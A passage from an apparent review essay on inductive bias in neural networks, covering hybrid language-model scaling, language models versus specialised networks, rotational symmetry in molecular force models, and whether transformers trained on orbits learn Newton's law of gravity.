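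They also prove that a hybrid can in principle solve the third task at any length. Neither a transformer with a fixed number of layers nor a recurrent network of this kind can do so, if some widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory are true.

The large hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer. If the two architectures had the same relationship between loss and exam accuracy, these savings should be equal. The hybrid seems to be slightly better at exam questions than a transformer with the same loss, which is a small departure from the pattern in *LLMs on the Line*. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the two runs differed in a few minor settings.

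The training text also affected how the hybrid compared with the transformer. After pretraining on general text, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and general question answering. After both models had trained further on selected text, the hybrid did better in all five groups of tests. When engineers prepared both models for long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored 95.8 and the hybrid scored 92.8.

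To find out whether the advantage grows with scale, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of each kind and fitted a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data. They couldn't distinguish the exponents of the two architectures statistically. When they set both exponents to 0.22, the constant in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. This difference of 12 per cent is worth more than it seems, because

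(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

The transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to make its data term equally small. But the exponents were estimated imprecisely, so the hybrid's advantage could still grow or shrink in much larger models.

It isn't obvious why the ability to follow swaps should help a model answer exam questions. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text involves a very large number of separate skills, and that a network able to represent more of them learns more from the same text. They leave the testing to others. In any case, the hybrid's advantage comes from a wider range of general operations, not from built-in knowledge of language, so it is stronger evidence against the view that architecture doesn't matter than against general-purpose design.

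### Language models in place of specialised networks

General language models can also process tables, molecules and graphs (networks of connections) if someone first writes them out as text. Rezaee examined how well this works for nine kinds of data, including computer code and protein structure. He selected the 186 works in his review, most of them from 2016 to 2026, by searching on 13 topics and following citations. As a check, he ran a separate search of two databases, which found 86 per cent of the selected works that could be used to test it.

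Rezaee classified each system by where it does the computation that depends on the data's structure. Some systems leave this computation entirely to a language model reading text, others have the model call specialised tools, and others use no language model. He also rated 43 of the studies for six possible sources of bias. Of the 258 ratings, 32 per cent were low risk, 13 per cent high risk and 55 per cent unclear, usually because a study hadn't reported enough.

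He identified ten recurring claims in the literature and concluded that nine of them weigh against replacing specialised models generally. Some of the strongest evidence comes from forecasting, where Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems and tested them on 13 datasets. The simpler systems were more accurate in most comparisons and needed as little as a thousandth of the computing time. Shuffling the input sequence barely changed the predictions, although the order of events should matter in a forecast. On graphs, Fatemi and colleagues changed only how they described each graph in words, and accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

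Other results favour language models. They do well on tables when only a few rows are labelled, but lose this advantage as the number of labels grows. MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tests. In some other comparisons, the language model had an unfair advantage. One filled in missing facts about people and places better than the other models, but it had access to descriptions that they were not given.

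Rezaee also points out that researchers haven't measured the quantity that matters most for claims about scale, which is the gap

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

where N is the size of the model or of its training data. The general model's loss can fall steadily while this gap shrinks, stays the same or grows. He searched for a study that had scaled a language model and a matching specialised network together and measured the gap between them, and found none. His review is therefore good evidence that rewriting data as text often loses useful structure, but it can't show that the loss persists in much larger models. Only 29 of the 186 works date from 2026, so most of the evidence also concerns weaker language models than today's.

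### Recent abilities and Sutton's objection

By late 2026, general-purpose AI models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also used computer-checked proofs to solve major open problems. These include the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), and the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

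Nobody had published these proofs before, so the systems can't simply have repeated them from their training text. The proofs are strong evidence of capability, but a proof checker examines only the finished proof. It would accept the same proof whether the system had a compact internal theory of the subject or tried thousands of approaches until one worked. The proofs therefore don't show whether the systems have optimal representations, or whether different systems share one.

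Sutton has a different objection to using language models as evidence for general learning. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models use a great deal of computation, as the bitter lesson recommends, but also rely on a lot of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. He also argued that a model trained to imitate text learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world.

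Patel replied that a model trained on text can be a good starting point for learning from experience, and that imitating so much text would require a model of the world. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into that approach.

The recent proofs support Patel's first point, since systems that started from human text have proved results that people had not. They don't show how much of this ability came from the text and how much from later training and search. The loss-to-loss results support Sutton's premise, because the choice of text affected a model's abilities far more than its architecture did. A model whose architecture contains almost no knowledge of chemistry or history can still learn a great deal about both from text that people wrote and selected. This is consistent with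 the network having a weak inductive bias, but the model still depends on human knowledge.

Language tests are a poor way to settle whether imitating text requires a model of the world, because nobody can write down the complete rules that generate ordinary text and compare them with what a model has learned.

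## Molecular energies and forces, with and without built-in symmetry

Unlike ordinary text, molecules obey exact rules that scientists can write down. One of these is rotational symmetry. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. This rule is a good test of built-in structure because an engineer can either build it into a network or let the network learn it from examples.

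Chemists need energies and forces to simulate how atoms move. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide both accurately but slowly, so researchers train networks to imitate the calculations. The network receives the element and position of every atom. It returns one number for the energy, E, and three numbers for the force on each atom. The force points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

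f = −∂E / ∂x

where x is the atom's position.

### Guaranteeing the symmetry or learning it

Suppose two atoms lie along the x axis and the bond between them is overstretched. The forces pulling them back together might be (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). If the pair makes a quarter turn onto the y axis, the forces must become (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0). A network without built-in symmetry receives the two orientations as different lists of numbers, and it can predict the forces correctly for one but not the other.

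A very simple network with built-in symmetry could compute the force on atom i as

f_i = Σ w(d_ij) · (x_i − x_j)

The sum runs over the other atoms j, d_ij is the distance between atoms i and j, and w is a function learned from data. Rotating the molecule doesn't change any distance, so the weights stay the same, but every arrow x_i − x_j rotates with the molecule. The predicted force therefore rotates too, whatever w is, which makes the network equivariant.

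Without built-in equivariance, engineers usually rely on augmentation with randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many copies this takes. They assumed that the network has to know the energy at points 0.1 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and that atoms up to 4 Å away matter. Covering a sphere of that radius takes about

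4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

orientations, which is feasible with a large dataset. By contrast, an atom with 30 neighbours has 30! (about 10³²) possible orderings of those neighbours, so no dataset could teach a network by brute force that the order doesn't matter. Most "unconstrained" networks for molecules therefore give up only the rotational symmetry and keep the others built in.

### Scaling exponents for four networks

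The strongest evidence for building in symmetry comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who trained four kinds of network for a single pass over 34 million molecules from OMol25, a public collection of quantum-mechanical results. All four use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly receives information from its neighbours, but they differ in how they handle directions. The last column of the table shows how many times smaller the loss becomes when compute rises a thousandfold, calculated as 1,000 raised to the power of the exponent.

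| Network | How it handles directions | Compute exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Uses raw arrows between atoms | 0.142 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | Combines arrows only in ways that rotate correctly | 0.173 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses only distances and angles | 0.255 | 5.8-fold |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed directional patterns that rotate correctly | 0.403 | 16-fold |

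According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 8 times eSEN's at 10¹⁸. The specialised network's lead grows with scale, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson would suggest.

However, the networks also differ in ways other than symmetry. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time and the others from two, which might explain its advantage over EGNN. A comparison within eSEN is cleaner, and its compute exponent improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it use more detailed directional patterns.

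The result also held up in several checks. Equivariant networks use graphics cards less efficiently, but the exponents still rose with symmetry when the researchers measured compute in hours of training. The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN persisted on a more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules. When the researchers trained both networks on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

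Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to get the benefit of symmetry without building it in. They added a symmetry loss, an extra term that measured the network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly improved how the loss fell with more data but left the compute exponent unchanged. Because the network processed six molecules for each original, its loss at a given amount of compute was higher by a factor of about 6^0.142, or 1.29. Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations helped a little but didn't change the exponent for model size. However, they tested only one simple symmetry loss and couldn't get training to work with another.

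### A transformer that receives only coordinates

Also in October 2025, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues reported much more favourable results for a general-purpose network in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. The network uses the design of the language model Llama 2 almost unchanged. Each atom enters as a token with its element and coordinates. The input doesn't specify which atoms are neighbours, and the network has no built-in rotational symmetry.

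The researchers trained the network on 4 million molecules from OMol25 in two stages. During pretraining, it predicted positions, energies and forces one token at a time, much as a language model predicts words. During fine-tuning, it predicted exact energies and forces. The researchers did use some knowledge of physics, by including rotated copies in both stages and computing a molecule's energy as a sum over its atoms.

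Afterwards, the forces it predicted for rotated molecules had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the correctly rotated forces. For a single force, 0.99 means the direction is off by about 8 degrees. The network had learned the symmetry closely but not exactly. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* reports a similar effect in small transformers trained on three-dimensional objects. The transformers' internal activations became less sensitive to rotation as the number of rotated copies increased.

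The transformer also learned which atoms are relevant to one another. Attention fell with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. Electrostatic force also falls as 1/r², and electrostatic energy as 1/r. Most early attention went to atoms within 6 to 12 Å, the range that engineers usually choose by hand for message-passing networks. In later layers, attention reached farther from isolated atoms than from tightly packed ones.

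Kreiman and colleagues offer a construction that shows how attention could produce such curves. Attention compares two atoms by multiplying their vectors, and

‖x_i − x_j‖² = ‖x_i‖² + ‖x_j‖² − 2 x_i · x_j

so an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) can compute the squared distance between the atoms. The next step of attention turns this into exp(−σr²), where σ is a learned number, and a weighted sum of such terms from several heads can approximate 1/r or 1/r².

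But attention measures how strongly one atom influences another's representation, not the force between them. Some heads also behaved differently, for instance by attending more to distant atoms. Networks can predict planetary orbits well without recovering the law of gravity, so a familiar-looking curve is weak evidence that the transformer has learned electrostatics.

To test this against a known answer, the researchers replaced the real energies with artificial ones, in which each pair of atoms contributed 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. They then fitted an exponent to the transformer's attention. With little data and a small network, the fitted exponents rose with the true ones but had the wrong values. They came closer as the data and the network grew, but remained somewhat too low, especially for the steeper laws. This is better evidence that scale helps a network find the right rule, but the rule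 was a single function of distance, far simpler than quantum mechanics.

### Accuracy at the same compute

Kreiman and colleagues compared their largest transformer with a small version of eSEN trained on the same molecules with about the same compute. They tested both models on molecules whose chemical compositions were absent from the training data. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

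| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training operations | about 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Average energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time for a system of 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error is 9 per cent lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41 per cent higher. The higher force error is a serious weakness because simulations use forces to move atoms. The transformer is faster despite having far more parameters, because eSEN uses each parameter many times and relies on operations that current chips handle less efficiently.

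In short simulations of ten molecules, the transformer produced distances between atoms that matched those from UMA, a larger specialised model, more closely than eSEN's did. But UMA is also a neural network, so the test measures agreement with another model rather than with quantum mechanics.

The transformer's loss fell predictably as the model grew to a billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Kreiman and colleagues didn't fit a similar scaling curve for eSEN, so they can't say whether the transformer would eventually overtake it at predicting forces.

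### Why the two studies point in different directions

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, but its loss soon stopped falling and they left it out of the main comparison. The "unconstrained" network in that comparison is a message-passing network, so its low exponent may not apply to transformers.

Kreiman and colleagues also had trouble with instability and changed the training procedure to deal with it. They processed 2,048 molecules at each fine-tuning step, limited the size of the adjustments, and resumed training with a smaller step size after each failure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only 64 or 128 molecules per step for their main networks. They also trained directly on energies and forces, without separate pretraining, which may have put general architectures at a disadvantage.

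Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also worked at a smaller scale, training each model on a single graphics card. Their largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters and needed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual formula, about 1/200 of the billion-parameter transformer's compute. If their curves continued to the transformer's budget, the unconstrained network would have about 25 times eSEN's loss, but the transformer's force error was only 1.4 times eSEN's.

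One possible explanation is that transformers scale better than unconstrained message-passing networks. Another is that an eSEN with 6 million parameters, trained repeatedly on the same 4 million molecules, is a poor use of so much compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the best model size and the best amount of data for eSEN grow at similar rates as compute increases, so a larger eSEN trained on more molecules might have done much better. A fair test would fit scaling curves for both designs on the same data, up to the larger compute budget.

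### Symmetry in a transformer

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) had already compared two transformers that differed mainly in whether rotational and translational symmetry was built in. Both predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Both were also given which surface points belonged to which object and kept the objects rigid, so even the transformer without built-in symmetry had a good deal of task-specific structure built in.

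With effectively unlimited data and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. The difference is within the margin of error. At every budget, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one. With an exponent near 0.25, the ordinary transformer would need about 2^(1/0.25), or 16, times as much compute to match it.

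Built-in structure seems to have improved the scaling law's constant without changing its exponent. The practical advantage may be smaller than 16-fold, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently.

When data were scarce, the equivariant network was much better, but augmentation closed this gap if the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over the data. Augmentation made no difference when each example appeared only once. Augmentation can therefore make up for scarce data, but it didn't remove the equivariant network's advantage in compute.

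The best-known case of removing built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's designers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used an ordinary design with augmentation instead. This shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but AlphaFold 3 is still highly specialised in other ways, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose network is enough. Its task is also different, because it predicts where atoms end up rather than the forces at every moment.

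### Results from 2026

Bigi and colleagues give the best evidence so far that a network without built-in rotational symmetry can outperform equivariant ones on molecules. Their network, PET, applies a transformer to the neighbourhood of each atom, so it still assumes that nearby atoms matter most, and its predictions don't depend on the order or absolute position of the atoms. On SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and peptides, PET had lower energy errors than the equivariant network eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but the researchers estimate that the total compute was similar.

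On a benchmark for discovering new materials, a PET with 730 million parameters scored about the same as eSEN at identifying stable crystals (0.924 and 0.925, respectively) and was better at predicting vibrations. The researchers averaged its predictions over many rotations, but this made a significant difference only to the predicted crystal shapes.

Small violations of symmetry can still matter. At low temperature, one crystal form of titanium is unstable but so symmetric that the forces on its atoms cancel exactly. An equivariant network leaves the crystal in this form. PET's forces don't quite cancel, so the crystal changes into a more stable form. This might help someone searching for stable materials, but it would mislead someone studying the original form. Engineers can prevent this change by removing the part of the force that breaks the symmetry.

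Conservation of energy is harder to do without. A network can predict forces directly or calculate them as the slope of its predicted energy. Direct prediction is two to three times faster, but the forces may not correspond to any energy, and a simulated molecule's total energy can then drift when it should stay constant. Bigi and colleagues found that networks with direct forces often did worse in practice than their test scores suggested, and they recommend direct prediction mainly for pretraining. Kreiman and colleagues had the same problem with their transformer. Further training with forces calculated from the energy corrected it in simulations of five molecules, but made training less stable.

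Even very low errors don't guarantee a correct simulation. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves this for a crystal in which every atom vibrates independently around a fixed point. The paper constructs an energy function that is nearly exact wherever the real crystal is likely to be, but has a false valley elsewhere. As the number of atoms grows, the average error shrinks exponentially, while the time a simulation can stay trapped there grows exponentially. This can happen even if the network fits all its training data perfectly and the simulation starts from a training example.

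Such errors are dangerous because simulations have so many dimensions. A simulation of 100 atoms has 300 coordinates. If a region of false arrangements is 10 per cent wider than the true region in every coordinate, its volume is 1.1³⁰⁰ times as large, or about 2.6 trillion times. The simulation will eventually spend most of its time in the false region unless the network gives that region a higher energy than the true one, by at least 29 times the thermal energy. Training examples from the true region don't teach the network to assign this higher energy. Ananth and Yue show that, under certain assumptions, such errors can occur even with built-in rotational symmetry. These are worst cases, and they don't show that any existing network fails this way.

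The field is moving towards a compromise. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) concludes that exact symmetry reduces the data a model needs but isn't always necessary with today's large training sets. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how two unconstrained networks handle symmetry in each layer. They found that adding only the minimum built-in structure made such networks more stable and accurate while keeping them flexible.

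### Similar representations in scientific models

Networks with and without built-in symmetry can reach similar accuracy, but they may not represent molecules in the same way. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues at MIT compared 59 models. Some took atomic coordinates as input, some took molecules written as strings of characters, and others were protein models or general language models. They gave the models the same structures and scored how closely each pair of models matched in which structures they represented as most alike. Such scores have known faults, but a different measure that used all the distances between representations gave similar results.

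Models that read coordinates had representations very similar to one another. Their representations were less similar to those of models that read strings, but still more similar than those of vision and language models have been on the same measure. The small molecules in this test were all close to their most stable shapes, so a string that lists the bonds contained most of the information in the coordinates.

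Among models of materials, those with lower energy errors had representations more similar to that of UMA, the most accurate model. Shared training data may explain part of this, since UMA and many of the others were trained on the same large dataset, OMat24. But similarity also increased with size among models of one design trained on the same data, which supports the idea that better models converge. MACE-OFF was an exception, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of the other accurate models.

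Penalties for breaking symmetry look more promising in Orb V3 than they did in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment. Orb V3 has no built-in rotational symmetry, but one version was trained with such a penalty and was among the most accurate at predicting energies. Its representation closely resembled those of equivariant models, while the representation of a version without the penalty did not. However, the version with the penalty also calculated forces from the energy, while the other predicted them directly, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

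Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many independent numbers each representation needs. Networks that discard a molecule's orientation needed the fewest, and unconstrained networks consistently needed more. Energy does not depend on orientation, so by the strict definition of an optimal representation, the networks that discard it are closer to optimal for predicting energy alone. A representation without orientation would not be sufficient for predicting forces, which depend on it.

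The researchers then tested the materials models on large molecules unlike anything most of the models had been trained on. The models predicted poorly, but by some measures their representations became more alike, because nearly all of them had lost the same information. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data had the most similar representations, even when their architectures differed. On the unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture had the most similar representations, as we would expect if inductive bias matters most outside the training data.

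## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The molecular networks trained on examples that included the correct forces. Planetary orbits are a stricter test, because a network can train on positions alone and researchers can then check whether it has worked out the force behind them. The right answer has been known since the seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force

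F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens), each with one star and up to ten planets. The network predicted each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than it would be if the network had predicted no movement.

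### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions don't reveal how a network makes them. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the trained network a small amount of data about a new task and examined how it filled in the rest. They call this test an inductive bias probe.

The simplest version uses a counter on a line of five positions, which they call a lattice. The counter starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. A network first learns to predict the next move. The state is the counter's current position, so "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both lead to the same state, position 2, while "right, right" leads to position 3. The probe then works as follows:

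1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled according to where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new coin tosses, until there are 100 sets of answers.

The same-state score measures how often two sequences that end in the same position get the same label. The different-state score measures how often sequences that end in different positions get different labels. If the network generalises by position, "right, stay" and "right, right, left" will always get the same label, while "right, right" will match them half the time, by chance. Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would have a perfect same-state score.

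They also applied the probe to the board game Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of pieces and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The table shows the scores of five kinds of network after pretraining.

| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
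| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five networks had learned their original task. Their top predicted move was always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet they often treated two routes to the same state differently. The transformer did worst on the lattice, where the other designs have the advantage of a summary that they update after each move.

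The networks seemed to group states partly by which moves are legal next. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. In Othello, the transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. For predicting a single move, this grouping is close to optimal in the strict sense, since it drops details that don't affect the answer. But those details affect later moves, so the grouping is not sufficient for following the game further.

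The Othello scores should be interpreted with some caution. Pretraining left the transformer's same-state score almost unchanged and lowered its different-state score from 0.84 to 0.62. But pretraining also improved the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more pieces, from 75 to 96 per cent, so the network had learned something useful about the board that the scores did not reflect. One possible reason is that the probe assigns unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single piece, so a network that represents the board perfectly but treats similar boards alike would score lower.

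Vafa and colleagues report that the scores correlate with performance on three such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published figures shows that, across the ten networks (five designs, each with and without pretraining), those with better combined scores were less accurate on all three tasks.

### Five formulas for one force

The new orbit tasks were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

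Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model couldn't infer the mass from the planet's positions. The training data therefore had to supply this information, and included the true force at two points on every test orbit. Within each orbit, the model had only to work out the effect of distance.

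A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions, a method called symbolic regression. On five samples it found five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five didn't contain the distance. A very simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible. The result was no better when the researchers trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

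They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law of gravity for each sample. But by their description, the samples were random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions. It seems more likely that the predictions followed no simple law and that the search found whatever formula happened to fit each draw.

Three language models from 2025 were also given the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their guesses for the missing values were poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether language models can work out the laws of invented worlds. In one example, a model inferred from trajectories that the force fell as 1/r instead of 1/r². The model wrote out a hypothesis and fitted it with code, so the example is evidence of scientific reasoning, but not of what a network's activations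 contain after it has learned to predict orbits.

### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how positions were encoded as input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. Each token starts with a random vector, so at the start of training bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 7,000. This tokenization removed the information that space is continuous, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours.

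Liu and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge the original network had recovered. They trained a linear probe to predict each bin's position from its token's vector and obtained an R² of about 0.86. The vectors captured the rough order of the bins but not fine detail. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using the probe's estimates, it broke up into four fuzzy clusters. They argue that a network can't calculate the force without reliable distances.

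This probe examined only the vectors the network starts its calculation with. Later layers may still have computed accurate positions, as the network's excellent predictions suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors might also store the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

To find out what determines the quality of the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With D training tokens and V bins, the results fitted

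1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. To cancel this out, the amount of data has to grow by a factor of

2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2

The fit covers at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and it fails badly at the scale of the orbit experiment. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that the benefit of more data shrinks at larger scales. Longer vectors barely improved the map, but reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 made it much better.

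### Ellipses or forces

Liu and colleagues made three changes, each adding an inductive bias. To encourage smoothness in space, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so that nearby positions have similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this but found that tokens worked better. This seems to be because small errors accumulate when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away.

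The second bias, stability, addresses this problem. During training, the researchers added random noise to the earlier positions so the network learned to correct errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every size of dataset, while without noise, the best version with tokens could give better predictions on large datasets.

The third bias is locality in time. Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its two latest positions and the force, approximately as follows:

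next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it continued in a straight line for another 0.2 time units, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), its correct position to three decimal places.

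Even the straight-line part of this calculation is awkward for a transformer. Liu points out in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion* that a plain neural network can do it easily.

The researchers trained some transformers that could use only the last two positions and others that could use up to 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

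| Positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network learned something like Newton's solution with a short context and something like Kepler's with a long one. As the context grew from short to long, the ellipse gradually became easier to read from the network and the force became harder to read.

Noise helps to explain the difference. If every position has a random error of size σ, the straight-line continuation from two positions has an error of √(2² + 1²) · σ, or about 2.2σ. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the error. The long-context networks predicted orbits more accurately, so the bias that led a network to represent forces also made it worse at its training task. In this case, training for accuracy favoured the representation further from the law of gravity.

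Both kinds of network had enough information for either solution. All the orbits in this experiment had the same sun, so a planet's position determines the acceleration, and its position and velocity together determine the ellipse. The representations differ in whether the acceleration or the ellipse is easy to extract.

Earlier researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravity with much stronger assumptions. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network with rotational symmetry and Newton's second and third laws built in. After the network was trained on 30 years of real data on the sun, planets and large moons, symbolic regression found the correct formula. Liu and colleagues assumed far less, but using a context of exactly two positions still builds in the fact that the law depends only on position and velocity, which is a substantial part of Newton's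 discovery.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* states that without the added biases, "it is impossible to learn". The experiments don't establish this, because they covered only one task.

### A good solution to a narrow task

Vafa told MIT's news service that the question was whether AI models had yet moved from good predictions to a world model, not whether they ever could (MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*). Training may also not have required this network to do so. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a ball without knowing any equations. When there are few tasks, several world models can perform equally well.

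Ellipses were a particularly good solution to the original task, and knowing the force could not have improved the predictions. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. They generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which even perfect data can't identify the law. Suppose the force on one planet falls as 1/r², while the force on another is spring-like and grows in proportion to r. If both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1, both planets can follow the same circle at the same speed. Recording more laps won't distinguish the laws, but releasing a planet from rest at a distance of 2 will, because its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 time units,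 its distance from the centre differs by about 0.14 between the two laws.

Most of the simulated orbits were not circles, so they ruled out the spring-like force, which produces ellipses with the sun at the centre. But they could not distinguish Newton's law from a rule for continuing Kepler's ellipses, because the two make the same predictions for every orbit in the training data. The theorems about world models apply to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and this network was trained for only one.

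### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force, testing them on 50 sets of orbits with properties outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
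|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

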